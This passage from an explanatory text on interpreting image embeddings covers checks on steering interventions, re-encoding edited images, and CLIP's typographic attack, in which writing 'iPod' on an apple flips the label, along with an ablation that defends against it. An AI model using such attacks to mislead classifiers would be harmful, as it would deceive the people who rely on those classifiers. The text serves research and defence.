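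Liu and Chen propose a different check. They limit each later neuron to the range of values it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The check worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

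In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. The figure was about 30 per cent in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. In that test, the researchers searched for a direction while excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. It is unknown whether the figures would be similar in image encoders.

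The risk seems greatest when an algorithm searches for whatever direction changes the output. Liu and Chen ran such a search on the pronoun task, in models with hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Regression and the difference of means are safer in this respect because they don't search for an effect on the output. The directions that de Senneville and colleagues take from a model's computation need more care, because the method selects them for their effect on the answer, though the researchers showed that the directions still work when the model has to answer a different question.

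### Encoding the edited picture again

Steering changes vectors inside a network, while a counterfactual image changes the input. We can connect the two by encoding the counterfactual image and checking whether its embedding moved as intended.

Let z be the original photo's embedding and z′ the embedding of the edited picture. The actual change is Δ = z′ − z. We can split it into a part along the intended direction, (v·Δ)v, and a remainder, r. For a linear head, the change in score splits in the same way:

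w·Δ = (v·Δ)(w·v) + w·r

Suppose w·v is 0.8 and the intended step along v is −0.5, so the score should fall by 0.40. After decoding and re-encoding, the embedding has moved by only −0.3 along v, but the score has fallen by 0.36. The movement along v accounts for 0.24 of this fall, and the other 0.12 comes from other changes in the picture.

This calculation needs a baseline, because decoding can alter a picture even without an edit. The same photo should also be decoded from its original embedding and after a step along a control direction, equal in length to the edit. The pictures should also be encoded with a second encoder, such as DINO, because a decoder trained on CLIP's embeddings might produce details that affect CLIP strongly but that people can't see.

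With DiDAE, this check could show whether an edit was invalid because the decoded image did not match the intended embedding or because a second network gave a different prediction from the classifier.

When the classifier is separate from the encoder, re-encoding the edited picture shows only whether the encoder detects the intended change. The classifier must also score the picture. Comparing the classifier's responses with the probe's predictions, one attribute at a time, can reveal that the probe relies on gender while the classifier relies on hair colour, as in the earlier example.

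### The apple labelled "iPod"

An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows how far a decoded picture can differ from a classifier's decision. They used photos of a Granny Smith apple, two of them with a word attached to the apple, and asked CLIP to choose among three labels:

| Photo | "Granny Smith" (%) | "iPod" (%) | "Pizza" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple without a label | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02 | 99.98 | 0 |
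| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33 | 0 | 5.66 |

This is called a typographic attack. When Ramesh and colleagues decoded the embedding of the apple labelled "iPod", unCLIP still produced apples and never an iPod.

The two results are compatible. If CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100, as in the earlier example, a probability of 99.98 per cent requires a cosine for "iPod" only about 0.085 higher than the cosine for "Granny Smith". The choice between these two labels depends on a single direction, the difference between the captions' embeddings. The decoder receives the whole embedding, most of which may still represent a round green fruit.

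A small step along that direction would change CLIP's label. If the two captions' embeddings have a cosine of 0.7, the difference between them has a length of about 0.77. A step of 0.11 along it would make the labels equally likely, and anything further would make "Granny Smith" the more likely label. The 0.11 step turns the embedding by about 6 degrees, much less than a typical unCLIP edit. The decoded pictures would probably show an apple both before and after the step, even though CLIP's label had changed.

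The decoder's weaknesses can also hide the cause. unCLIP struggles to produce readable text, even when a prompt asks for a sign with particular words. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embedding may not record spelling precisely. unCLIP also has trouble with the relative sizes of objects and with detail in complex scenes, which the researchers attribute partly to its small initial image. If a decoder garbles the word on the label, a viewer can't tell that the word determined the answer.

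Joseph and colleagues provide more direct evidence that CLIP uses such writing. They compared ordinary photos with copies that had misleading words written on them, and found that 495 of 49,152 features in the last layer were associated with the writing. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks from 66 to 72 per cent, 63 to 67 per cent and 54 to 79 per cent, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.7 percentage points.

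A decoded picture is therefore the decoder's estimate of a likely image given the entire embedding, and it can't by itself show which part of the embedding a classifier used. If a small step along an age direction changes a decision without visibly changing the decoded face, the classifier may still have responded to that direction. If the decoded face gains glasses as well as wrinkles, the glasses may come from an association the decoder learned in training. A better way to find the cause is to change one visible thing in the original photo and run the classifier again. With the label removed, CLIP classifies the apple as "Granny Smith".
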